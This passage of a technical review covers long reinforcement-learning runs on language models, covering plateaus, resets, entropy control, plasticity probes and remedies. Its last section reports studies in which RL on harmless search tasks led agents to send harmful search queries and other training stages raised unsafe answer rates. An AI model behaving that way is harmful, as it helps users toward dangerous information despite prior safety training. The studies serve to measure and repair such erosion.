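When the researchers simply extended run 1, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. At other times, scores levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference policy jumped. The researchers responded to both problems with a hard reset, which replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the current policy and clears the optimiser's running averages.

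Over training, average scores rose by 13.9 points in programming, 18.1 in instruction following, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The paper gives the gain in mathematics as 14.7 points in one place and 15.7 in another. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the original model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of tags.

### What a reset can repair

A hard reset doesn't change the policy's weights, so any dead units and collapsed features remain. If the model starts improving again after a reset, damage to its weights was probably not the main obstacle.

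The reset before run 2 is the easiest to interpret because the other settings stayed the same, whereas the later resets coincided with a doubling of the number of attempts. Even for run 2, the inference holds only if training continued from the deteriorated weights. The paper describes only what happened to the reference and the optimiser, so training may instead have resumed from weights saved before the drop, which would also have undone any damage. The inference does fit the spectral analysis by Zhu and colleagues, who found that the singular values of NVIDIA's model had barely changed after more than 3,000 steps.

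A reset could have helped by removing the pull of the old reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* favours this explanation and reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on. With so small a β, this is somewhat surprising. At each position, the penalty's average gradient on a token's score is

β · ( π(a) − π_ref(a) )

which can never exceed 0.0001, while advantages are typically around 1. The penalty could dominate on average only if the gradients from the rewards almost cancelled out. A single sampled token can feel a much stronger pull, but its probability would have to fall to a ten-thousandth of its reference value before the pull matched an advantage of 1.

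Clearing the optimiser's averages might have mattered more. Adam's slow-moving average of squared gradients can slow training long after a spike in the gradients. If that average is normally 1, a gradient 100 times the usual size adds 10 to it, which shrinks the following steps to about 30 per cent of their normal length. After 1,000 more updates, they are still less than half as long as normal. A reset removes this effect at once, although capping the gradients would largely prevent it. The researchers always reset the reference and the optimiser together, so their runs cannot separate the two explanations.

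### More attempts and fresh problems

NVIDIA's researchers later extended the training to about 3,000 steps, where progress stalled again. Two follow-up studies restarted the resulting model with different remedies.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of attempts per prompt from 16 to 512. With 16 attempts, another 134 hours on 64 GPUs raised the mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0 and the programming score from 52.0 to 52.7. With 512 attempts, the scores reached 62.6 and 53.3 after 98 hours, and 63.0 and 54.2 after 174 hours. These gains are small, but they came from the same weights that had seemed unable to improve much further.

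More attempts at a problem make a rare success more likely. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 15 per cent with 16 attempts and more than 99 per cent with 512. *BroRL* adds a theoretical reason for making more attempts, based on a simplified single update. In that update, sampled answers always increase the total probability of correct answers, but unsampled correct answers can lose probability. The expected weight of an unsampled answer with probability p is p²(1 − p)^N, which shrinks as the number of attempts N grows.

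Besides changing the number of attempts per prompt, the comparison used eight times as many attempts in total at each step and a higher learning rate. The larger batch may explain part of the gain. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that larger batches raised the level at which scores eventually settled. When they fixed the total number of attempts per step and varied the attempts per prompt between 8 and 32, the results hardly changed.

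The other remedy was new data. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) found that only about a quarter of the 136,000 prompts still produced both successes and failures in 16 attempts. The rest no longer gave the model anything to learn from. The researchers then had GPT-5 turn textbook answers, forum solutions and code into more than 700,000 multiple-choice questions, in which the model had to pick the missing steps of an argument. About 70 per cent of these gave mixed results.

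Training the stalled model for another 1,100 GPU-hours with the new questions raised its scores by 2.7 points in mathematics, 2.1 in programming and 3.5 in science. The same amount of training without them raised scores by 0.6, 1.0 and 0.1. Most of the tests were not multiple-choice, so the model had not merely learned the multiple-choice format.

These two explanations for the plateau overlap, because whether a prompt is exhausted depends on how many times the model tries it. *BroRL* raised the share of usable samples from 41 to 62 per cent by increasing the number of attempts per prompt from 16 to 512.

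Lu and colleagues also applied NVIDIA's recipe to the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which stalled after about 300 steps, whereas the smaller model had kept improving for more than 2,000. Another 156 steps on the old prompts lowered the larger model's mathematics score from 71.7 to 70.4, while 270 steps with the new questions added raised it to 73.8. If plateaus came mainly from accumulated wear on the network, it would be odd for the larger model to stall so much sooner. Running out of useful problems easily explains the difference, because a stronger model solves them faster.

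### Long runs without resets

A long run can keep improving without resets. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as NVIDIA and trained it for 4,380 steps on 17,000 mathematics problems. They used ordinary GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit, no KL penalty and fixed settings throughout. The model's average score on nine mathematics tests rose from 37.7 to 54.9 per cent without a lasting plateau. NVIDIA's model scored 53.1 per cent on the same tests after using about twice as many tokens, though its training also covered four other subjects.

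This fits the idea that NVIDIA needed resets partly because it used a reference penalty. But He and colleagues also used different data and half the learning rate, and they say they cannot tell which choice made their run stable.

Adding a penalty for overlong answers, however, did produce a plateau. Entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 in the original run, and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50 per cent instead of 55. Also adding a more lenient answer checker lowered accuracy to 45 per cent. Since a change in the reward was enough to cause the plateau, the length of the run cannot have been the only cause.

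Even this run was short compared with training runs of small networks. It made about 17,500 gradient updates, at four per step, while the Atari agents of Moalla and colleagues made roughly half a million or more. It didn't collapse, but that is therefore weak evidence about much longer runs.

Khatri and colleagues went further. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours, and a much larger mixture-of-experts model for 7,100 steps. They used no reference penalty. The success rate R on held-out mathematics problems followed an S-shaped curve in the amount of computation C:

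R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In their best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, a run reaches 90 per cent of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times. Beyond that point the run looks stalled, even if nothing has gone wrong.

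A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 8-billion-parameter run closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. If plasticity loss had been building up, the later scores should have fallen below the prediction. This is the best evidence so far that a model can keep its plasticity through a long run, but plasticity loss early in the run would have lowered the fitted ceiling and gone unnoticed. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so they did not test whether the model had become worse at learning anything else.

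The performance ceiling depends on the recipe as well as the model. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing the mismatch between the training and inference engines. Dropping prompts that the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time also raised it. An engineer who saw only a run with the lower ceiling might have concluded that the model could learn no more.

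### Keeping entropy up, or going back

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, argue that one reason entropy tends to fall in long runs is the noise in each update, which arises because each batch is a random sample. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and noise moves the first to either 0.6 or 0.4 with equal chance. The average probability stays the same, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. They prove that, under certain conditions on the shape of the entropy function, this noise lowers entropy on average. They propose a looser penalty than the usual one, which preserves variety among correct answers while leaving more room for the reward to rise.

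Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, control entropy directly. They derive how reinforcing a token with probability p changes the entropy H at its position:

dH/dη = − A · Φ(p), with Φ(p) = p (ln p + H) − Σ_v π_v² (ln π_v + H)

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ is 0.04 for the common one and −0.36 for the rare one. Reinforcing the rare token raises entropy nine times as much as reinforcing the common one lowers it. But the common token appears nine times as often, so the effects cancel if all advantages are equal. Entropy falls when the common tokens tend to have higher advantages.

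The two sides nearly balance, so a small correction can reverse the trend. Whenever average entropy drops below a target, STARE increases the advantages of the least likely tokens in successful attempts. Once entropy recovers, STARE returns to ordinary GRPO. With no KL penalty, this kept training stable for more than 5,000 steps on 7-billion-parameter models and more than 1,500 steps on 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy on two AIME competitions was 4 to 8 per cent higher than with DAPO, a popular GRPO variant that raises the upper clipping limit. The tests included an agent that used tools over several turns.

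Research agents make very long attempts, so their runs have far fewer steps. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use and 128,000 tokens of context. Generating the attempts for one step took up to 36 minutes, and the final model was trained for only 25 steps. Late in the original run, entropy fell sharply and scores on held-out questions stopped improving.

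The researchers went back to the checkpoint from step 20, restored its weights and optimiser state, and continued with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent scored higher than in the original continuation. Unlike NVIDIA's reset, a rollback undoes damage to the weights, so the recovery is consistent with either lost exploration or a damaged network. But at two updates per step, the run had made only about 50 updates, which leaves little time for damage to build up gradually.

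Tang and colleagues also give a rule for when to roll back. Entropy falls in healthy runs too, as the agent becomes surer of good actions. The rule therefore triggers a rollback only if entropy has dropped by a set amount while the average answer score has barely moved, and this holds for several checks in a row. It could still trigger a needless rollback when a model has reached its ceiling.

### Telling the causes of a plateau apart

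The most reliable way to find the cause is to start several short runs from the stalled checkpoint and change one thing in each. The table lists what to look for first and which change should restart learning.

| Possible cause | Sign in the training logs | Change that should restart learning |
|---|---|---|
| Solved or unsolvable prompts | Most groups have all successes or all failures | New prompts of medium difficulty |
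| Lost exploration | Low entropy and nearly identical attempts | More varied or more numerous attempts at the same prompts |
| Reference penalty | The penalty's gradient rivals that of the rewards | A new reference, with the optimiser state kept |
| Stale optimiser averages | Unusually small steps after a spike in the gradients | A cleared optimiser, with the reference kept |
| Numerical mismatch | The two engines increasingly disagree about the same tokens | Matching engines or higher precision |
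| Lost plasticity | No reliable sign | None of the above; a late checkpoint also learns a new task more slowly than an early one |

The signs are easy to check but can mislead, because a prompt can produce mixed rewards without being useful. Chen and colleagues found mathematics problems that the model occasionally solved but learned nothing from. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) advises engineers who see a flat success rate despite some rewards to ask first whether the task is within the model's ability.

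A remedy that fails is also less informative than one that works. Matching the engines will not restore a model damaged by months of bad updates, and new prompts will not help a policy that gives the same answer every time. Lost plasticity becomes a likely explanation only once the other remedies have failed, both alone and in combination, and a test using supervised examples of a new task confirms it.

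A model that starts improving again after a remedy may still have lost some plasticity. With 512 attempts per prompt, NVIDIA's stalled model gained 1.3 points in mathematics over about 11,000 GPU-hours, while it had gained roughly 15 points over the original 16,000 GPU-hours. The remaining problems were harder, which may explain the whole slowdown, but a network that had begun to learn less from each batch would have produced a similar curve.

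## How can plasticity be measured and protected during a run?

A training team can test whether a long RL run has reduced a model's plasticity by running a probe task on checkpoints from different points in the run. Published experiments with shorter training provide most of the controls the test would need.

### A test with saved checkpoints

Suppose a team saves the weights at steps 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. It gives each checkpoint a fresh optimiser, so that stale Adam averages cannot affect the result, and trains all five on the same unseen task, such as using a tool invented for the test with its own command syntax. Each checkpoint gets the same examples in the same order and the same number of updates.

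The team should compare whole learning curves, because copies can end at the same score and still differ in how quickly they reach it, as they did in the experiments by Schulz. Those experiments measured each copy after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates, so most measurements fell early in training. The gain is then

G = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M − s₀

where s₀ is the score before training and s₁ to s_M are the later measurements.

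If all five curves look alike, the probe may be too easy to reveal a difference. The team can check this by running the probe on a copy of the model that it has damaged on purpose. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to produce such a copy. The researchers updated a Llama model with 3 billion parameters 200 times on one small batch of mathematics data, then trained it normally on the rest. Its mathematics scores never recovered from the early overfitting. Some of that damage may have been forgetting rather than plasticity loss, but if the probe gives similar results for such a model and a healthy one, it is not sensitive enough.

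Testing five checkpoints on three probe tasks, with three random seeds and both SFT and RL, requires 90 short runs. A team could begin with 18 runs, using only SFT on the checkpoints from steps 0 and 3,000, and test the others only if these two differ.

### What can distort the comparison

Checkpoints rarely start with equal scores. Suppose the step-0 copy starts at 20 per cent and then scores 30, 45, 60 and 70, while the step-3,000 copy starts at 40 and then scores 46, 56, 66 and 72. Their average gains are 31.25 and 20 points, so the later copy seems to have lost plasticity. But if no copy can exceed 75 per cent on this task, both achieved about 57 per cent of the possible improvement. Neither way of calculating the gain is always fair, so the best solution is to use a task on which every checkpoint starts near zero.

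Transfer from earlier training can also hide a difference in plasticity or create an apparent one. An RL run on mathematics might speed up learning on a coding probe even if the network has become less plastic. Schulz's copies show how prior practice can hide a difference. The copies with meaningful rewards had an advantage of 3.02 points across all targets, but only 0.61 points (95 per cent interval −0.52 to 1.82) on a target sequence that every copy had already practised in another game. The results of the Vietnamese probe by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also depended on the language that came just before it. Several unrelated probe tasks are therefore safer than one.

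The scale of the weights is harder to deal with. In many language models, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights in one matrix and halving its outgoing weights leaves the outputs unchanged but alters how fast each set of weights learns. Schulz removed such differences by dividing each unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. This is right for isolating other causes, but growing weights can themselves cause plasticity loss, so a team that probed only rescaled copies could remove the damage it was looking for. It should first probe the weights as they are, and rescale them only to find out whether scale explains a difference. It should also probe a copy that keeps its old Adam averages, to find out whether they slow the actual run.

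The best learning rate may also change during a run. If a late checkpoint learns slowly at one rate, the team should try a few others before concluding that it has lost plasticity.

### Why the probe needs both SFT and RL

RL can fail because the model never finds a good answer to reinforce. Suppose the early copy succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts at the new task. About a third of its groups of eight attempts then contain both a success and a failure, which gives a learning signal. If low entropy has reduced the late copy's success rate to 0.5 per cent, only 4 per cent of its groups provide one. The late copy would learn much more slowly even if its network could learn equally well from each example.

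SFT gives both copies the same correct answers. If the late copy keeps up under SFT but falls behind under RL, lost exploration is the likely cause. If it falls behind under both, plasticity loss becomes much more plausible. The late copy might also fall behind only under SFT, because RL has made it less likely to write in the style of the example answers. Short answers, such as single commands, are therefore a better test.

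The RL probe is still necessary because it tests the kind of training the team will continue. On a very small task, it can also avoid sampling noise. Schulz's game had only four possible answer sequences, so the test computed the expected reward exactly from the model's probabilities.

### What cheap signals can warn of

Measuring feature rank, weight norms, dormant units and gradient norms requires no extra training, so a team can record them throughout a run. These measurements can give the team a reason to run the probe, but their interpretation depends on the network.

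In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash compared several signals in PPO agents that collected jewels in small mazes. Agents with larger weights and more dead units had lost more performance by the end. Gradient size alone had no significant linear relationship with this drop in performance. In a regression that combined five signals, weight size and gradient size predicted reward in the training mazes, but the number of dead units no longer did. In unseen mazes, only the number of dead units still predicted reward.

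A falling gradient norm can accompany plasticity loss, but it is not a reliable sign of it. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found falling gradient norms in large value networks that were losing plasticity, but the overtrained language model of Liu, Liu and colleagues had unusually large gradients and still learned less from RL. In GRPO, gradients also shrink when more groups consist entirely of successes or failures, whether or not the network has lost plasticity. A team can make these causes easier to tell apart by computing gradients on a fixed set of example answers.

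Counting dormant units is a poor way to measure plasticity in transformers. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why activations can mislead in modern networks. Residual connections add the outputs of several branches, which obscures what each unit contributes. Normalisation rescales the outputs. With activation functions other than ReLU, a unit can have an output near zero and still learn. Transformers usually have all three properties.

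Feature rank can give early warning of the extreme collapse seen in Atari agents, if the team measures it on the same stored inputs each time. A moderate fall doesn't necessarily mean that information has been lost, because rank can fall when one direction grows and the others stay intact. Weight norms are good for detecting the slowdown that growing weights cause in normalised networks, but RL barely changes them in language models. A flat weight-norm curve therefore rules out that slowdown but not other kinds of damage.

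### Resetting individual units

Sokar and colleagues proposed ReDo, which checks for dormant units at regular intervals. It gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The reset hardly changes the network's output, since the unit was contributing almost nothing. But the unit now responds to some inputs, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient at the next update and it can become useful again.

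ReGraMa, the gradient-based version by Liu, Wu and colleagues, performs the same reset but chooses units by a different score:

g_i = E‖∂L/∂h_i‖ / (average of the same quantity over the layer)

Here L is the loss and h_i is the unit's output. A unit with a score below a threshold has almost stopped receiving a learning signal. In an agent that controlled a simulated dog, ReDo often reset units that still had large gradients and missed others that had almost none. ReGraMa improved learning in several kinds of robot-control agents. Both scores are relative to the layer, so neither would reveal a layer in which all gradients had shrunk equally.

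In a language model, the gradient-based score can also be low for useful units. For example, a unit that stores knowledge of French grammar may receive almost no gradient from a batch of web-shopping tasks. Resetting it would destroy that knowledge, and the damage would not show up in the batch.

Continual backpropagation, by Dohare and colleagues, replaces a small number of units throughout training instead of waiting for them to become dormant. It picks the units with the lowest utility, which depends on how active a unit is and how large its outgoing weights are. New units are exempt from replacement for a while so that they have time to become useful.

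### Moving all the weights

Shrink-and-perturb acts on the whole network:

θ ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_random

θ_random is a fresh set of random initial weights. With α = 0.5, a weight of 0.8 and a random draw of −0.1 give 0.35. Shrinking counteracts weight growth, and the noise can make inactive units respond again.

A soft version makes a tiny change after every update. Juliani and Ash used 1 − α = 0.000001. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient would take about 693,000 updates to halve. Each update draws new noise, so most of the noise averages out, leaving a spread only about 0.07 per cent as large as that of the initial weights. The soft version is therefore very close to ordinary weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that weight decay also improves plasticity in language models.

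Regenerative regularisation adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the network's starting weights. This penalty pulls weights more strongly the further they move from θ₀, so weights that receive little gradient from the rest of the loss drift back. Normalise-and-project, one of the methods in *Plasticine*, uses normalisation layers and periodically rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm, which keeps the effective learning rate from falling. Transformers already contain normalisation layers, so only the rescaling would be new.

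Plasticity injection adds capacity without changing the output at first:

f(x) = h_old(x) + h_new(x) − h_copy(x)

The last two terms start as identical random networks, so they initially cancel out. Training then changes only h_new. But if h is a single linear layer, the three weight matrices add up to one matrix of the same size, so the combined layer can't represent anything the old one couldn't. This may be one reason the method did poorly for Juliani and Ash, who applied it only to the final layers.

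SingularClip, by Kastner and colleagues, periodically forces every singular value of a weight matrix into the range from 1/c to c. With c = 4, singular values of 5, 1 and 0.01 become 4, 1 and 0.25. Without the lower limit, small singular values could keep shrinking, and gradients along those directions would shrink with them. Clipping changes the matrix as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared differences, while bringing all the values into the range.

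Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, go further and try to set all singular values to 1 while changing the weights as little as possible. Their approximation repeatedly replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Five rounds multiply a very small value by at most 7.6, so the weakest directions can remain weak.

### Which remedies worked

Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents for ten rounds. Between rounds they either scrambled the agent's view, replaced its 100 mazes or added 100 new ones to the old. Some popular remedies failed:

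- **Resetting the final layer** did not prevent plasticity loss in any of the three settings.
- **Plasticity injection** did worse than no remedy in all three.
- **CReLU**, an activation function that keeps both the positive and the negative part of a unit's input, failed when the view changed.
- **ReDo** helped to some extent, but did worse than no remedy when mazes accumulated.

Layer normalisation protected performance on the training mazes but not reliably on new ones. Combining it with either soft shrink-and-perturb or regenerative regularisation protected performance on both, and the soft shrink-and-perturb combination did best overall. Results were similar in the platform game CoinRun. These agents faced abrupt changes between rounds, so the ranking may not hold for the gradual changes of an ordinary RL run.

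Other comparisons gave partly similar results. Han and colleagues also found that plasticity injection did poorly in agents with replay buffers, and that ReDo and continual backpropagation did poorly in image classification. On five series of image tasks, SingularClip outperformed periodic resets, shrink-and-perturb and methods that control only the largest singular values.

Interventions to protect plasticity can hurt performance when a network has lost little of it. When Kastner and colleagues trained robot-control agents with one update per step of experience, agents with no intervention did better on average than those with resets or SingularClip. The interventions helped only with four or eight updates per step, where plasticity loss was worse. On one hard task, agents with full resets never earned any reward because each reset erased their progress before they could reach it.

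### Transfer to language models

A random reset does far more damage to a language model because it erases pretrained knowledge. Han and colleagues pretrained a GPT model with 0.1 billion parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained it further on a larger mixture of web and Wikipedia text. Resetting all the weights before the second stage gave worse results than leaving them alone. Shrink-and-perturb helped, and orthogonalising the weights helped more. But the second stage still included the old data, so the model could relearn what the intervention had damaged. In an RL run on shopping tasks, the model would not have that data to relearn from.

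Milder random perturbations can work with larger datasets. *CoPeP* (2026) repeatedly updated protein language models, which are trained on sequences of amino acids, as new data arrived. Shrink-and-perturb did better than continuing to train without it, but replaying older data did best. Here too, the models kept training on the kind of data they had been pretrained on.

For RL, the natural solution is to pull the weights towards those of an earlier version of the model. The target can be the base model, as in the blending that repaired an overtrained SFT model, but pulling towards it also undoes SFT. Using the model from just before RL avoids this, because only the RL is undone.

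Either way, the reset discards part of the training. Suppose each 500-step interval moves the weights by a distance d in the same direction, and the team then moves them halfway back to the target. The distance before successive resets is d, 1.5d, 1.75d and so on, so the model never keeps more than two intervals' worth of movement, however long the run lasts. Less frequent or weaker resets raise this limit, but they also restore less plasticity.

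Liu, Wang and colleagues tried this kind of reset on language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, which train a model to prefer the better of two answers. Their procedure, LoRR, goes over each batch of prompts three times and moves part of the network halfway back to the initial model before each pass. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of mathematics problems.

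| Weights moved back | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.7 | 36.1 |
| All layers | 37.8 | 36.5 |
| Attention output projections | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| Feed-forward down-projections | 42.8 | 38.3 |
| Feed-forward up-projections | 39.3 | 36.3 |
| Output layer | 40.5 | 36.4 |

Moving all layers back left the GSM8K score almost where it had been before training, at 37.7 per cent. Resetting only the attention output projections, the matrices through which attention layers pass on their results, gained 1.3 and 1.8 points over no reset. The gains are small, and choosing the best of several options on the same tests tends to exaggerate them.

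LoRR also mixes old data with new answers and gradually adds an SFT loss, so its results do not isolate the effect of resets. Across six mathematics tests, the Llama model averaged 28.35 per cent with LoRR, compared with 27.2 per cent with repeated DPO. Almost half of that gain came from one additional correct answer on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. The main experiments measured accuracy on mathematics and other questions, not how fast the models learned a new task.

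Before adding resets to a long agent run, a team could therefore test them on two copies of the step-3,000 checkpoint. It would apply the reset to one copy, leave the other unchanged and run the same probe on both. It would also continue the original RL task with both for the same number of steps, because a reset lowers the score at first and is worthwhile only if the reset copy later overtakes the other.

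## Does further RL weaken the safety training a model already has?

Whether safety training survives later RL is a question about forgetting and drift, not plasticity, though the two are related. A model that changes easily may also lose its safety training easily, while one that resists change might keep its refusals but be hard to correct. However, Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining could make a model both harder to fine-tune and more forgetful, so resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that safety training will last. Small weight changes during RL don't guarantee it either, since Shiromani found that they can alter outputs far more than random changes of the same size.

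### Harmful searches after harmless training

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used PPO or GRPO to train instruction-tuned models to answer harmless factual questions using a search engine. The models, Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, already refused most harmful requests before this training. The reward depended on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference and whether the format was right.

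The researchers then gave the models harmful requests from four public collections. Another language model scored the refusals, the answers and each search query for safety. RL changed the average refusal scores by less than one point. For example, when asked about money laundering, a trained Qwen model declined and searched for the legal consequences instead. However, the Llama model still sent harmful queries in 57 per cent of cases when it searched the web.

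The damage became clear when the models had to search before they could refuse. Yang and colleagues either gave the models a short instruction to begin with a search or wrote the first words of the reply for them. This made the instruction-tuned models less safe too, but the RL-trained models were much worse, with query safety up to 69.6 per cent lower. They often sent several harmful queries in a row.

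The reward could explain this. A query that closely follows the wording of a factual question often finds the answer, so RL strengthens the habit of searching for whatever the user asked. The training never rewarded the model for holding back. The new habit seems to override an older one, which can happen without any damage to the network.

To see what had changed inside the models, Yang and colleagues computed a direction from activations at the point where a search begins:

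d = ( m₊ − m₋ ) / ‖ m₊ − m₋ ‖

For Qwen, m₊ is the average activation for harmful requests when the model has to search first, and m₋ is the average when it can refuse and then search for something safe. For Llama, comparing harmful with harmless requests worked best. Over 200 steps of GRPO, the projections of the smallest Qwen model's and the Llama model's activations onto their respective directions grew to about 2.5 times those of the original models. Query safety fell over the same period, while accuracy on the factual questions rose.

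The figure of 2.5 is a ratio, so it doesn't show the absolute size of the shift. A move from 0.02 to 0.05 would give the same ratio as one from 0.2 to 0.5. To test whether the direction matters, the researchers added twice the vector d to the original Qwen model's activations. This raised its query safety from 36.1 to 64.5 out of 100, even though adding d should move the model towards the harmful end by the paper's own definition. The sign may be a mistake, but as reported, the test is better evidence that the direction affects safety than of which end is harmful.

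The same direction can serve as a penalty during RL:

reward = r_task − λ · max( 0, cos(h, d) )

Here r_task is the reward for answering correctly and h is the activation of a frozen copy of the original model at the start of the search. With λ = 16, the penalty restored query safety to its pre-RL level, with little loss of accuracy and 0.3 per cent more computation. Training needed no harmful prompts, because 10 to 14 per cent of the harmless queries already had a positive projection. These projections averaged about 0.04, so the penalty on them averaged about 0.64, which is large compared with the reward for a correct answer.

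Yang and colleagues also tried a random direction, which did not help. But none of the 30,016 training queries had a positive projection on it, so the penalty never applied and the run was ordinary RL. A random direction that produced penalties would have been a better control.

### Safety gains that survived helpfulness training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different kind of safety. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug without specifying the new dose, and a safe agent would ask for the dose rather than guess.

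The four open models that Plaut tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, usually acted at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore had to train them for safety before testing whether the training would last. Both the safety stage and the later helpfulness stage used DPO on pairs of better and worse attempts, with low-rank adapters. The attempts came from a stored collection of 3,888, which other models had mostly produced. The measure of persistence was

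P = ( S_both − S_help ) / ( S_safe − S_help )

S_both is the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. S_safe and S_help are the scores after only one of the two. If S_safe is 2.5, S_help is 1.5 and S_both is 2.34, then P is 0.84, meaning that 84 per cent of the safety gain survived. The average P on held-out tasks was also 0.84, both with the usual penalty for departing from the starting model and with a weaker one. P for individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

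Gains from the first stage do not always last, however. When Plaut trained for helpfulness first and safety second, only 4 to 11 per cent of the helpfulness gain survived on average. Safety training therefore had the stronger effect in either order, perhaps because the helpfulness training was weak. The models already scored about 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness before any training, so helpfulness training alone had limited room to raise their scores. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled this out. Safety training might not hold up as well against stronger helpfulness training.

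Two differences could explain why these agents kept their safety training better than the search agents did. With DPO, these agents learned from a fixed set of attempts, whereas the search agents learned from their own attempts during RL, so a habit could reinforce itself. Safety and helpfulness were also more compatible in ToolEmu. An agent that gathers information before acting can get full marks for both, so helpfulness training need not discourage caution. In the search agents' training, a refusal would have earned no reward for the answer.

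Plaut also used a different kind of test, giving the agents ordinary tasks. The search agents' refusals had looked intact too, until Yang and colleagues forced an early search. A similarly targeted test might have revealed a loss of safety in Plaut's agents.

### Rises and falls across the stages of OLMo 3

Researchers can also look for erosion in public models whose developers release a checkpoint after each training stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its Instruct and Think branches start from the same base model and go through SFT, DPO and RL in that order. The table gives the percentage of unsafe final answers on two sets of harmful requests.

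| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT improved safety the most. DPO then made both branches less safe. RL reversed some or all of this loss on SORRY-Bench, but on AILuminate both branches ended up less safe than they were after SFT. The loss of safety during DPO contrasts with Plaut's results, where safety largely survived a second round of DPO. So the algorithm alone doesn't determine whether safety lasts, and the behaviour that the training data favour probably matters more.

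Five other OLMo 3 checkpoints went straight from the base model to RL, without any safety training. On SORRY-Bench, 39.0 per cent of the base model's answers were unsafe. That rate was 10.3 per cent after RL on instruction following, 35.1 per cent after RL on mathematics and 55.7 per cent after RL on general tasks, so RL can substantially lower or raise it.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RL, because the data and objectives also changed between stages. Latif and colleagues sampled only one answer per request, so small differences, such as 3.0 versus 3.9 per cent, may be noise.

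### Teaching safety before post-training

How a model first learns to behave safely may affect how long that behaviour lasts. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) moved safety training to a stage between pretraining and SFT. They used about 185,000 prompts, 23 per cent of them harmful. For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document covering the goal, relevant facts, possible consequences and best response, followed by its reasoning and an answer. After a larger model filtered the results, they trained the base model on about 200 million tokens of this text using next-token prediction.

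For Qwen3-4B, this reduced the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) from 34.1 to 6.6 per cent. The researchers then trained both the original base model and the mid-trained one with GRPO on 5,000 prompts. One version of the run mixed general tasks with safety prompts and rewarded safe answers, while the other used only general tasks.

Leaving out the safety prompts lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the base model but by only 1.4 points for the mid-trained one. These are differences between two finished runs, not losses during a single run. The base model had no safety training to lose, so the 13.2 points are mostly safety it would have gained with the prompts. The mid-trained model evidently didn't much need safety prompts during RL. It finished 5.9 points ahead of the base model when both received the prompts, so it must have been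 about 17.7 points ahead when neither did.

After SFT on only general examples, the attack success rate against the mid-trained models rose from 8.4 to 11.2 per cent with 1.7 billion parameters, from 6.6 to 7.6 with 4 billion and from 4.9 to 5.1 with 8 billion. These rises may have been small partly because of the SFT itself. Its examples followed the same pattern of reasoning as the mid-training, including thought about consequences, and its system prompt described the assistant as safe. This kind of general SFT also made the original 4-billion-parameter base model safer, reducing its attack success rate from 34.1 to 13.6 per cent. An RL run on web shopping might not give a model practice in this kind of reasoning.

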